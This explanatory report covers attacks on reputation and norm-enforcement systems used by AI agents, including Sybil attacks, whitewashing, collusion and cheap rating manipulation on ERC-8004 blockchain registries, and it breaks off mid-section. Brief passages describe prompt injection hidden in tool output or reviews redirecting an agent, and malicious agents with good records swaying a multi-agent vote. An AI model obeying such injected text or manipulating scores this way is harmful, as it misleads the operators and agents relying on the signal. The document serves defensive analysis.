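# Security of Reputation Systems and Norm Enforcement in AI Agent Applications

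## What are reputation systems and norm enforcement, and where do AI agents meet them?

A reputation system collects evidence of how people, firms or programs have behaved and turns it into a signal, such as a star rating, that strangers use to decide whom to trust. Norm enforcement means catching and penalising participants who break a community's rules. Both developed online around human users, mostly buyers and sellers on auction sites. AI agents, which are programs that act on people's behalf, now depend on them too, and anyone who can corrupt the signal can steer what those agents buy, install or accept as true.

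*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A scientific assistant is assembling a dataset of candidate superconducting materials and needs a unit-conversion tool that it has never used, which an outside community runs on its own server. A security certificate can establish who operates the server, but not whether the conversions are right. The tool might be abandoned, or its output might contain a prompt injection, meaning text planted to redirect the program that reads it. Suppose the assistant can find out only the tool's score, which is compiled from the reports of other programs that have used it. The assistant sends its data if the score is high and looks for another tool if it is low.

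The assistant is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions such as buying, posting or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. The agent is also the relying party, because it reads a reputation and acts on it. Each report behind the score is a feedback record, and the aggregation rule is the formula that turns many records into one score. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. The same score may therefore be high enough for a rough draft but too low for a medical calculation.

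A norm is a rule of behaviour that a community expects its participants to follow, and an enforcement mechanism is the procedure for detecting, judging and penalising breaches. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to breaking or keeping a norm. In practice, most sanctions on agents are negative, such as a fine, a lower rank or removal from the platform.

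### From conduct to score

A reputation passes through five steps: identity, feedback, aggregation, display and decision. An attacker needs to corrupt only one of them.

Reputation systems and norm enforcement have to link conduct to an identity, such as a username, a blockchain address or the name of a software package. This is already difficult for online services because the same service can appear under many slightly different addresses. Cairn, the reputation platform that Chard and colleagues built, has to merge these variants before it can pool their ratings. Attackers can create many identities and use them all (a Sybil attack), abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing), or acquire an identity whose good reputation someone else built.

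The next step is feedback, which people can write by hand or software can generate. In Cairn, a small add-on to the coding agent Claude Code sends each tool call, with an excerpt of the result, to a small language model, which judges the call and writes the rating. An attacker can file false ratings or put phrases into a tool's output that sway the model. Cairn's scoring guide therefore gives the lowest possible mark to any content that tries to instruct the agent reading it. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that a system that counts only praise is immune to smears but gives honest members no way to warn others about a participant who is faking praise.

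At the aggregation step, an attacker can target the formula or the machine that computes it. Hoffman and colleagues treat the formula as the upper bound on a system's resistance to attack, so careful implementation cannot fix a formula that is easy to game. A central authority keeps the computation simple but becomes a single point of failure. Without a central authority, a participant that stored its own score could report a false one, so some designs have several other participants calculate the score and take a majority vote.

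The last part of a reputation system is the display, which the relying party reads. Cairn gives an unrated tool a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, and an interface that omitted the confidence would make an unknown tool look mediocre. Search results can also mislead. Chard and colleagues tested whether Cairn's search could find the right tool or data source from a description of a task. The correct entry appeared in the top five results only 34% of the time when its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for other entries. Failure reports resemble the wording of a task less than success stories do. An agent that finds no warning therefore has only weak evidence that none exists, which benefits an attacker with a bad record.

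The last step is the decision, where an attacker needs only a score that clears the relying party's threshold. Decisions also determine what evidence the system will collect next. Chard and colleagues simulated a population that included agents that always answered wrongly, and measured how well the scores exposed them. They used F1, a measure that accounts for both missed culprits and wrongly flagged innocent agents and has a maximum of 1. When agents picked partners at random, F1 reached 1.00. When agents protected themselves by refusing to deal with any partner below a fixed score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because the excluded agents received no more requests and therefore no more ratings.

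### From rule to penalty

Some norms need no enforcement because the system makes them impossible to break. For example, the software for ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on public blockchains, rejects any rating of an agent that comes from the accounts controlling that agent. Most norms cannot work this way, so the system relies on consequences for participants who break them. Enforcing such a norm involves setting a rule, detecting a breach, reporting it, reaching a verdict and imposing a penalty.

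Yan and colleagues divide norm enforcement among several roles. A detector notices actions that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether the action broke the norm and what should follow, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction changed anything, and a legislator revises the rules based on the record. In their small example, an agent called Alice must complete a task within three seconds. If she fails and there is no emergency, she incurs a fine, which a second agent, Bob, must apply within two seconds. Bob is also subject to enforcement, and faces removal from the system if he does not apply the fine in time.

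Attackers can exploit every stage of norm enforcement. They can use gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose, or try to influence whoever revises it. They can avoid detection by breaking the rule where nobody looks, or by behaving well until the checks relax. They can file false reports, which accuse participants who have not broken the norm, or frighten honest witnesses into silence. If there is a judge, they can deceive it. The simplest mechanism that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests has no judge, and any report removes its target at once. Attackers can also benefit from the penalty itself when it falls on someone else. In the paper's simulations, agents compete for a limited total reward and removal sets an agent's later rewards to zero, so each rival can gain from it.

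Reputation and norm enforcement affect each other. Often the only penalty for breaking a norm is lost reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes arrangements in which agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. Lowering an agent's score therefore penalizes it without a court or a fine. Enforcement also depends on reputation, because the reporter's reputation often determines whether anyone believes a report. Ye and Steinhardt's stronger mechanisms keep a running estimate of each agent's reliability, which falls when the agent files false reports.

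Weighting reports this way is sensible, since it gives a throwaway account's accusation almost no weight. It also makes a good reputation more useful to an attacker. An agent that has earned credibility through months of honest work can use it to make a single accusation against a competitor, and the system will give that accusation more weight than a stranger's.

### Where agents meet these systems

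Public agent registries are directories where anyone can list an agent or look one up. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a set of registries to let agents from different organisations find and choose one another without prior trust, for jobs from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. The set has one registry for identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by mid-May 2026, when the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of them.

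Skill marketplaces offer add-on instructions or code that give an agent a new ability. Chard and colleagues report that one such marketplace, SkillsMP, and a registry of tool servers together list millions of skills and thousands of servers. Nobody can review that many entries by hand, so much of the sorting relies on download counts and stars.

On social networks for agents, such as MoltBook, people deploy personal agents that post and interact with other agents. Upvotes determine which posts get attention, and community rules are supposed to limit what agents do to win upvotes.

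Automated markets let agents buy services, sometimes from other agents, with payment built into the exchange. One payment protocol, x402, settles payment within the same web request that delivers the service, which leaves little time to reconsider. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's more conventional store for business software, lets customers rate agent products much as they would other products.

Teams of agents use reputation to decide whose answer counts. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, discuss it and combine their answers into one. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct point, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If the team weights votes by past performance, and the three malicious agents together outweigh the other seven, it answers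 (3, 1).

### From auction sites to language models

The first large reputation systems solved a problem of trade between strangers. A buyer on an auction site could not inspect the goods and would probably never meet the seller again, so the seller had little reason to be honest. Public ratings gave sellers a reason, because future buyers would see how they had treated earlier buyers. *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* (Zacharia and Maes, 2000) reports that eBay simply added up ratings of +1, 0 and −1 from the last six months, while Amazon's auctions used an average.

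Reputation systems involved software agents early on. Zacharia and Maes worked on Kasbah, an experimental market in which users gave programs a desired price, a limit and a deadline, and the programs negotiated over books and CDs for them. The users' reputations influenced how the programs bargained. Zacharia and Maes also noticed that a user with bad ratings could leave and return under another name, a weakness reputation systems have had ever since. They suggested that a score should never fall below a beginner's, which removes the reason to start again. But everybody then distrusts beginners, so honest newcomers have to accept worse deals.

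File-sharing networks had no central company to keep ratings, and anonymous users were flooding them with decoy files and the occasional worm. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina had participants rate one another and weighted each opinion by the reputation of whoever held it. They reasoned that peers who are honest about the files they provide are likely to be honest in their ratings too. In simulation, the method cut bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants were colluding against it. But it starts from a few participants trusted in advance, and Kamvar and colleagues stress that none of these may belong to the colluding group.

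Researchers studying multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact, were meanwhile asking how one agent should judge another when no authority controls either. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt combine an agent's own experience, rules about roles and relationships, reports from witnesses, and references supplied by the agent being judged. Their model helped simulated agents choose better partners, but the simulation assumed that all agents exchanged information honestly. Jurca and Faltings, who regarded reputation as a "softer notion of security", addressed that assumption by designing payments, handled by broker agents, that would make telling the truth the rational choice.

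That last idea transfers poorly to language models. It works on agents that calculate their own advantage, but Ye and Steinhardt note that the behaviour of language-model agents depends on training and prompting and can shift in unexpected ways. An incentive that would keep a rational agent honest may have no effect on a language-model agent.

Easily created identities, by contrast, are an old problem that has grown in scale. An auction-site cheat had to open accounts one at a time, whereas Xiong and colleagues found a single Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents. Ratings also expire faster. eBay's score covered the previous six months, but a rating in Cairn loses half its weight in three days, because the services it describes change quickly and agents can produce fresh ratings after every call. Fast expiry removes outdated praise, but it also leaves only a few days of honest evidence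 to offset a burst of false ratings.

The deeper change is that everything now reaches the agent as text. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast older agents, which called tools through fixed, formal interfaces, with language-model agents, which read descriptions in ordinary language and work out what to call. The newer agents handle unfamiliar tools far better, but this approach also makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. A dishonest review may fool a human shopper or an agent, but the agent may also follow instructions written in it, because the review enters the model through the same channel as the operator's instructions.

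Norms have changed in a similar way, from formal logic to ordinary language. Bădică and colleagues give an example of the older style, a logical rule that an agent entering the park must pay the fee. A program can check that without any interpretation. The modern equivalent is a sentence in the agent's prompt telling it to respect privacy and communicate politely, and somebody has to decide what that covers. Ye and Steinhardt gave their agents rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, and used a language model to judge which agents had broken them. Even with no attacker interfering, this model agreed with a more expensive one on only 81 to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations.

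## How can a reputation score be manipulated?

Most manipulation of a reputation score uses only actions the system allows. The attacker opens accounts, makes deals and files ratings, and the aggregation rule turns this activity into a misleading score. How much activity this takes depends on the rule, and a plain average can be manipulated with very little.

### False ratings and the average

Ballot stuffing means filing fake positive ratings to raise a score, and bad-mouthing means filing fake negative ones to lower it. Both work because a system that doesn't require proof of a deal can't distinguish a real customer's rating from an invented one.

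Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to be t. After one more rating, v, the mean becomes (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for v gives:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 60, an attacker can raise the average to 90 with a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 60 = 690, provided the system accepts any number. A long honest record offers little protection, because the attacker can submit a larger number. Xiong and colleagues apply this calculation to ERC-8004, which summarises ratings with a plain mean and accepts values as large as 10^38. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would take its score to zero.

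The obvious repair is to cap ratings at some maximum, M. The attacker must then file k top ratings, which bring the mean to (nm + kM)/(n + k). This reaches the target when k is at least:

n(t − m)/(M − t), rounded up to a whole number

With a cap of 100, the attacker in the example needs 20 × 30/10 = 60 top ratings, three times the number of honest ratings. The cost of the attack therefore grows with the number of honest ratings, although a typical rating on a public blockchain costs a few cents or less.

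Caps leave successful participants more exposed to bad-mouthing. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 90 drops to 60 after ten ratings of zero, whereas the climb from 60 to 90 took 60 top ratings. A good score is already close to the maximum, so a false top rating is only slightly above it, while a zero is far below it. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a security analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes how people extort well-rated sellers by threatening them with bad feedback. It cites a 2004 survey in which 38% of respondents reported retaliatory feedback in the previous six months, feedback extortion, or both. A designer can make scores less sensitive to negative ratings, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that participants who actually misbehave can then continue for longer.

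Another fix is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. The usual argument for the median is its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted ratings that lets an attacker move a score as far as they like. The median's breakdown point is about 50%, while an uncapped mean's is zero because one corrupted rating is enough, however many honest ones there are. With 20 honest ratings and 19 false ones, for example, the median can be no higher than the highest honest rating.

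That does not make the median safer against every attack. Suppose all 20 honest ratings are 60 and the cap is 100. Seven extra ratings of 100 lift the mean to 70 and leave the median at 60, but 21 lift the median to 100 and the mean only to about 80. The median can also jump when opinion is divided. Ten ratings of 40 and ten of 80 have a median of 60, and a single extra rating of 100 moves it to 80. If ratings are already capped, switching to the median therefore improves protection against small campaigns but weakens it against large ones.

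### One attacker with many accounts

If a system accepts only one rating per account, an attacker needs 60 accounts to file 60 ratings. Opening those accounts is a Sybil attack, which works wherever accounts are easy to open and the system treats each one as a different person. A central authority may be able to tie each account to a real person or firm, but ENISA considers the problem difficult in large systems without such an authority.

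A seller can benefit from extra accounts even if they never file a rating. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe an attack they call proliferation. If two sellers offer the same product and a buyer who knows neither picks an offer at random, each seller has an even chance of making the sale. If one seller lists the product through nine accounts while the other uses one, the first seller's chance rises to nine in ten. That seller may then deliver what the buyer ordered, so no complaint appears.

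Collusion has the same effect as a Sybil attack but involves separate parties who agree to rate one another well, or to rate a rival badly. It works because the system treats every rating as independent evidence. Requiring proof of a deal does not stop colluders, because they can make real deals with each other. Hoffman and colleagues note that colluders can make these deals faster than honest participants can build up ordinary business, and that researchers observed this pattern in a file-sharing system called Maze.

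Finding a closed group of colluders in a large network is computationally hard, even though a group that deals almost exclusively with itself should stand out. Colluders can also disguise this pattern by dividing the work. In what Hoffman and colleagues call an oscillation attack, one team cheats while another behaves honestly and supports the cheaters' ratings. When the first team's reputation falls too low to be useful, the teams swap roles.

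A milder approach is to give repeated praise less weight without trying to identify the colluders. In *ReputationChain*, Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated small groups of firms that kept completing successful deals with the same partners. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' average reputation rose by 0.37 under a plain mean and by 0.14 under their own rule, which discounts repeat deals between the same pair and gives less credit to firms with few different partners. When they removed only the discount for repeat deals, the rise was 0.18, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the model. The rule also penalizes some honest firms, since a supplier with one loyal customer looks much like a colluder.

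### Starting again under a new name

A plain mean is undefined for a newcomer with no ratings. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a rule that handles this case. In its simplest form, each deal is either good or bad, and the score estimates the probability that the next one will be good. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the score is:

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The extra numbers amount to one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad deal. They give a newcomer a score of 1/2 and matter less as real deals accumulate. The name comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The score is the distribution's expected value.

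The newcomer's score gives sellers with bad records a reason to whitewash them by opening new accounts. A seller with 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones has a Beta score of 3/12, or 0.25, but would get 0.5 with a new account. Under this rule, a new account raises the score of any seller with more bad outcomes than good ones.

An agent with a low reputation can escape it by taking a new identity. Jøsang and Ismail assume that no participant can do this. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) argues that the assumption fails in real use, where a low score gives an agent an incentive to start again. Zacharia and Maes proposed starting newcomers at the lowest score, which would remove that incentive.

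### Good conduct as an investment

Some attackers file no false ratings at all. They earn a good score honestly, or acquire one, and then exploit it.

The Beta score changes slowly once a record is long. A seller with 98 good outcomes scores 99/100, or 0.99. If those were all small deals and the next is a large fraud, the score drops only to 99/101, or about 0.98. It would take 98 frauds to bring this seller down to a newcomer's 0.5. Kerr and Cohen call this weakness "value imbalance" because a rating for a trivial sale counts as much as one for an expensive sale.

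Jøsang and Ismail recount a case that combined this method with collusion. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

Jøsang and Ismail's system can weight ratings by the value of the deal. If a seller with a score of 0.99 commits a fraud worth 100 small deals, and the fraud counts 100 times, the score falls to 0.495, just below a newcomer's 0.5. This penalty is fitting, but it comes after the buyer has lost the money, and the seller can escape it by whitewashing, or rejoining under a new identity. ENISA adds that such weights give participants little reason to behave honestly in small deals, and suggests separate scores for different categories of transaction instead.

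The system can also let old ratings fade, which makes a recent fraud easier to notice but an older one easier to hide. Suppose every rating loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives. Even an endless run of good deals then produces a score of only about 0.92. One fraud cuts it to 0.83, a much sharper drop than without fading, but after 20 more good deals the score is above 0.90 again.

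A seller can also exploit the delay before ratings appear, which Kerr and Cohen call reputation lag. If buyers pay in advance and goods take two weeks to arrive, a dishonest seller can cheat every customer for two weeks while keeping a clean score. No aggregation rule can help, because the bad ratings do not exist yet. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the delay by overloading the service that calculates or distributes scores. Hoffman and colleagues observe that an automated application may have to keep making decisions during such an outage, and will then deal with participants whose bad records it cannot retrieve.

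Reputation deters a seller from cheating only if the seller wants future business. A seller who plans to leave can therefore cheat as much as possible before leaving. Kerr and Cohen consider this exit problem extremely difficult to combat and say it affects most systems. Whitewashing makes it worse, because a seller can leave under one name and come back under another.

Reputation theft lets an attacker use a score without earning it. The attacker takes over someone else's identity, or impersonates its owner, and either profits from the good reputation or ruins it. This works because whoever controls an identity gets its score. A filter for false ratings won't detect the theft, because all the ratings are genuine. ENISA warns that participants with high reputations are the most likely victims.

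### Trust passed along links

EigenTrust, the file-sharing algorithm mentioned earlier, weights each opinion by the reputation of the participant who holds it. Each participant scores every other participant by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative score with zero. It then divides each score by the total of its scores, so that its trust in all the others adds up to 1. Kamvar and colleagues explain that without this division, malicious participants could subvert the system by giving one another arbitrarily high scores.

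The algorithm next calculates each participant's overall score. If participant j has a score of tⱼ and places a share cⱼₖ of its trust in participant k, then j contributes tⱼ × cⱼₖ to k's score. The sum of these contributions is k's new score. Because this changes how much k's own opinions count, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

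Kamvar and colleagues describe a visitor who wanders through the network, choosing each next stop according to how much the current participant trusts each of the others. A participant's score is the share of time the visitor spends with that participant in the long run.

If colluders place all their trust in one another, a visitor who enters the group never leaves. Even if honest participants place only 1% of their trust in the group, by mistake or because the colluders sometimes supply good files, the group eventually collects all the trust in the network.

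EigenTrust's defence is a small set of pre-trusted participants, such as the network's designers. At every step there is a fixed chance that the visitor jumps back to one of them. If that chance is 10%, the colluders' long-run share of trust, x, satisfies:

x = 0.9 × [x + 0.01 × (1 − x)]

The terms in the square brackets are the visitor's time already inside the group and the 1% of honest trust that leads into it. The solution is about 0.08, so the group ends up with about 8% of the trust instead of all of it. The share rises to about 39% if one of three pre-trusted participants belongs to the group. If all three are honest but 10% of honest trust leads into the group, rather than 1%, the share is about 47%.

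In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations of the EigenTrust reputation system, colluders did more damage when they earned some trust from honest participants. When 40% of participants formed a ring and supplied only bad files, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest participants, who accidentally supplied bad files 5% of the time. In a network with 20 colluders and 53 honest participants, the colluders did the most damage by supplying good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad.

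Colluders were even more efficient when they divided the work. Some, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, supplied only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners who supplied only bad ones. To cause 5,000 bad downloads, the colluders had to provide about 400 good files, compared with more than 1,000 when each of them mixed good and bad. Honest participants had no reason to rate the spies poorly, because they had received only good files from them.

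EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero, so a cheat gains no score by returning under a new name. To give newcomers a chance to prove themselves, the algorithm picks a participant with zero trust to supply a file 10% of the time. An attacker with thousands of fresh accounts can take nearly all of these picks, sending one bad file from each account before discarding it, and honest newcomers would almost never be picked. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but this makes little sense where the legitimate participants are also programs.

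The EigenTrust paper acknowledges that its algorithm does not address a participant who sends one virus in every hundred files. Like a seller who commits one large fraud after 98 small deals, this participant has an excellent record and does harm only rarely.

### Cheaters against five published models

Kerr and Cohen tested reputation systems against simulated sellers that cheated strategically, whereas designers of such systems had often used sellers that cheated at random. The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack under test. Buyers learned 14 days after paying whether a seller had cheated them. They always reported honestly and could see one another's reports, which favoured the reputation systems over the attackers.

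The five models differed in the evidence they used. In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers relied only on their own experience. The Beta model pooled everyone's reports. In TRAVOS, buyers relied on their own experience if they had enough of it. Otherwise they asked others, giving less weight to those whose past reports had been inaccurate. Yu and Singh's model also started from personal experience but included an explicit measure of uncertainty. In Basic Trunits, sellers had to put up units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale, and they forfeited the units if they cheated.

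The table shows the average cheater's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A value above 100 means cheating paid better than honesty.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
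| Re-entry (whitewashing) | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Several attacks at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Sellers could profit from cheating even when it drove away most of their customers. Honest sellers kept 25% of the price as profit, whereas a seller who shipped nothing kept all of it, so it needed only a quarter of the sales to earn as much. Under the Beta model, cheats who re-entered the market sold 57% as much as honest sellers but made more than twice the profit.

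In the reputation-lag attack, sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The Beta model resisted this attack well, apparently because buyers had already identified reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones. The re-entry attack undermined that advantage by making reliable sellers hard to find. Its sellers never intended to deliver anything, so they could advertise every product in the market, including those they could not make, and their offers crowded out the honest ones.

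Some protections backfired. TRAVOS discounts other buyers' reports to guard against liars, but no buyer lied in this market, so the discount only slowed the spread of accurate warnings. Experienced TRAVOS buyers also ignored warnings when a familiar seller began to cheat. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because sellers had to stake more units on higher-priced sales, but it gave every new account free starting units, and cheats who re-entered under new accounts used those to keep cheating.

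Keeping the model secret would not have helped. The last row of the table covers cheats who didn't know which model was in use, so they ran every attack except proliferation at the same time through different accounts. They made their money through the accounts whose attacks worked, while the rest made no sales.

These figures show that the attacks can work, but not how large the losses would be in a real market. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, and new accounts were free. Kerr and Cohen report only one example run for each case, although they say that results varied little between runs. But they did not try to tune the attacks, so a more careful cheat might have earned more.

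Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later used proof rather than simulation to show that an agent alternating between honest and dishonest periods can always find a cycle that lets it exploit four models indefinitely. These include Yu and Singh's model and FIRE, an integrated model by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt. No fixed cycle worked against a fifth model, AER, because the agent needed more honest deals in each cycle to reach the same level of trust.

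## Can the ratings of agents on public blockchains be trusted?

In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, only buyers who had paid could leave ratings. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identities and reputations, lets almost any account rate any agent, whether or not it has paid that agent. Researchers who have examined the records agree that the raw scores are a poor basis for choosing an agent, but they disagree about how much of the feedback is fake.

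### What the registries hold

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can write to for a fee and nobody can alter without being noticed. People write to it from accounts, called wallets, and one person can open as many as they like. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and about four days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two networks with lower fees.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token can point to a registration file, stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, description and the addresses where other programs can reach it. An owner can register an agent without adding a file. Xiong and colleagues found no link to a file for 53% of agents on Ethereum, 9% on BSC and 37% on Base. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of agents on these chains, respectively, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

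The reputation registry holds the feedback. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to blockchains, says each feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value, the number of decimal places in it, and tags for what it measures. The reviewer can attach a link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment. The reviewer can also revoke a rating, which marks the record without deleting it, and anyone can add a response.

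Some of these records contain little information. According to Quicknode's record browser, a reviewer gave agent 9382 on Ethereum a score of 100 under the tag "privacy" on 6 February 2026. The attached comment praises audited implementations of ERC-8004 but does not mention the agent's work. The file lists no task or payment.

Under the validation registry, a validator could repeat an agent's job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran. The registry was not yet running in mid-May 2026, so anyone deciding whether to trust an agent had to rely on the ratings alone.

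The only built-in check on reviewers is that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it. The software compares only wallet addresses, so an owner can get around this rule by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

### What the designers left to others

De Rossi and colleagues describe their contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and they expect others to build services that decide which reviewers to believe. They acknowledge that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they do not offer the raw average rating as a measure of trust. In the version now running, the function that averages an agent's ratings works only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include.

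Quicknode makes a reasonable case for this design, arguing that no single policy on Sybils would suit every use. Its own browser marks down feedback from wallets with little history. But callers who have to supply a list of trustworthy reviewers need some way to recognise them, and Xiong and colleagues report that the expected layer of reviewer reputations does not yet exist. A few services, such as Helixa, calculate their own scores, but these help only their own users.

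Earlier drafts were stricter. The August 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues kept ratings off the blockchain and required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. An autumn revision moved scores onto the blockchain, limited them to between 0 and 100, and kept the authorisation as a digital signature. On the proposal's public discussion page, a developer asked the team to remove both the compulsory score and the signature, arguing that the signature inhibited feedback without solving the Sybil problem. The version that launched has neither the signature nor the 0–100 limit.

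The developer was right about ballot stuffing, since an agent could always authorise its own fake clients. But the old rule would have made bad-mouthing harder, because a rival would have had to get the agent to accept a task before leaving a bad rating. Now the rival needs only a wallet. The old limit would also have blocked single enormous ratings.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026. They found that the registry met none of the four conditions they consider necessary for relying on a score when some participants are dishonest. The values must be comparable, a few false ratings must not control the result, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn.

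| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
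| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The values are not comparable because reviewers use the same field for different measurements. ChaosChain Labs' *trustless-agents-erc-ri*, a sample implementation of the standard, gives examples in which revenue of $560 and a response time of 560 milliseconds both appear as 560, although a higher number is better for revenue and worse for response time. On Base, all 2,946 records with the tag "trade" have the value 0, apparently meaning "false", and all 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" have the value 1, apparently meaning "true". An agent with one rating of 90 out of 100 and one such vouch would average 45.5.

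A relying party can average only ratings that share a tag, but reviewers do not agree on what the tags mean. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median is 4 and a quarter are 86 or higher. Some reviewers seem to have rated out of 5 stars and others out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents rated on more than one chain. If the scores measured a lasting quality of the agent, they should broadly agree. For 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The clustering of scores on BSC would weaken any correlation, and the reviewers may have been measuring different things, but a buyer would still learn almost nothing from comparing the two scores.

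The scores are also easy to raise, even when ratings are capped to stop extreme values from distorting the mean. Xiong and colleagues assumed that someone checking an agent's score caps ratings at 100, averages only those with tags that seem to use that scale, and trusts agents that score at least 90. One more rating of 100 was enough to bring the median agent on each chain to 90, and five were enough for between 68% and 88% of agents.

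This weakness comes as much from having too few ratings as from using a mean. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. A median would do little to protect an agent with two honest ratings, because three false ones would outnumber them.

Hardly any feedback includes evidence of an interaction. Xiong and colleagues searched the attached files for a proof of payment or a link to a task, and on every chain at least 98.7% of records had neither. This evidence is optional, so an honest reviewer may leave it out. The researchers therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that the x402 protocol uses. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

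The payment check counts a payment to anyone, so a reviewer can pass it without ever having paid the agent they rated. It also misses reviewers who paid by some other method or from another wallet, and those who had no reason to pay. For example, a service that tests whether agents respond to requests could file accurate ratings without buying anything.

Manipulating ratings costs very little. The median fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base, and the median agent needs only one rating. At Base's median fee, filing as many ratings as the whole chain had accumulated by mid-May would cost about $330.

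What an attacker would gain is less clear. For agents on Base with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace to them, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, but it includes everything the agent received. A false rating would add only a fraction of that, so the possible gain for a typical agent was probably only cents. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores changed anyone's choice or caused any financial loss.

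Some agents earn more than these figures suggest, because the calculation leaves out payments to shared wallets and payments made through escrow. The amounts at stake could also grow. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments, notes that the registry does not limit how much a buyer risks based on a score. A rating that costs a fraction of a cent could therefore influence a very large payment.

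### How reliable is the Sybil count?

Unlike the problems described so far, the finding that most reviewers are Sybils depends on knowing who they are, and it rests on an inference about who paid for their wallets.

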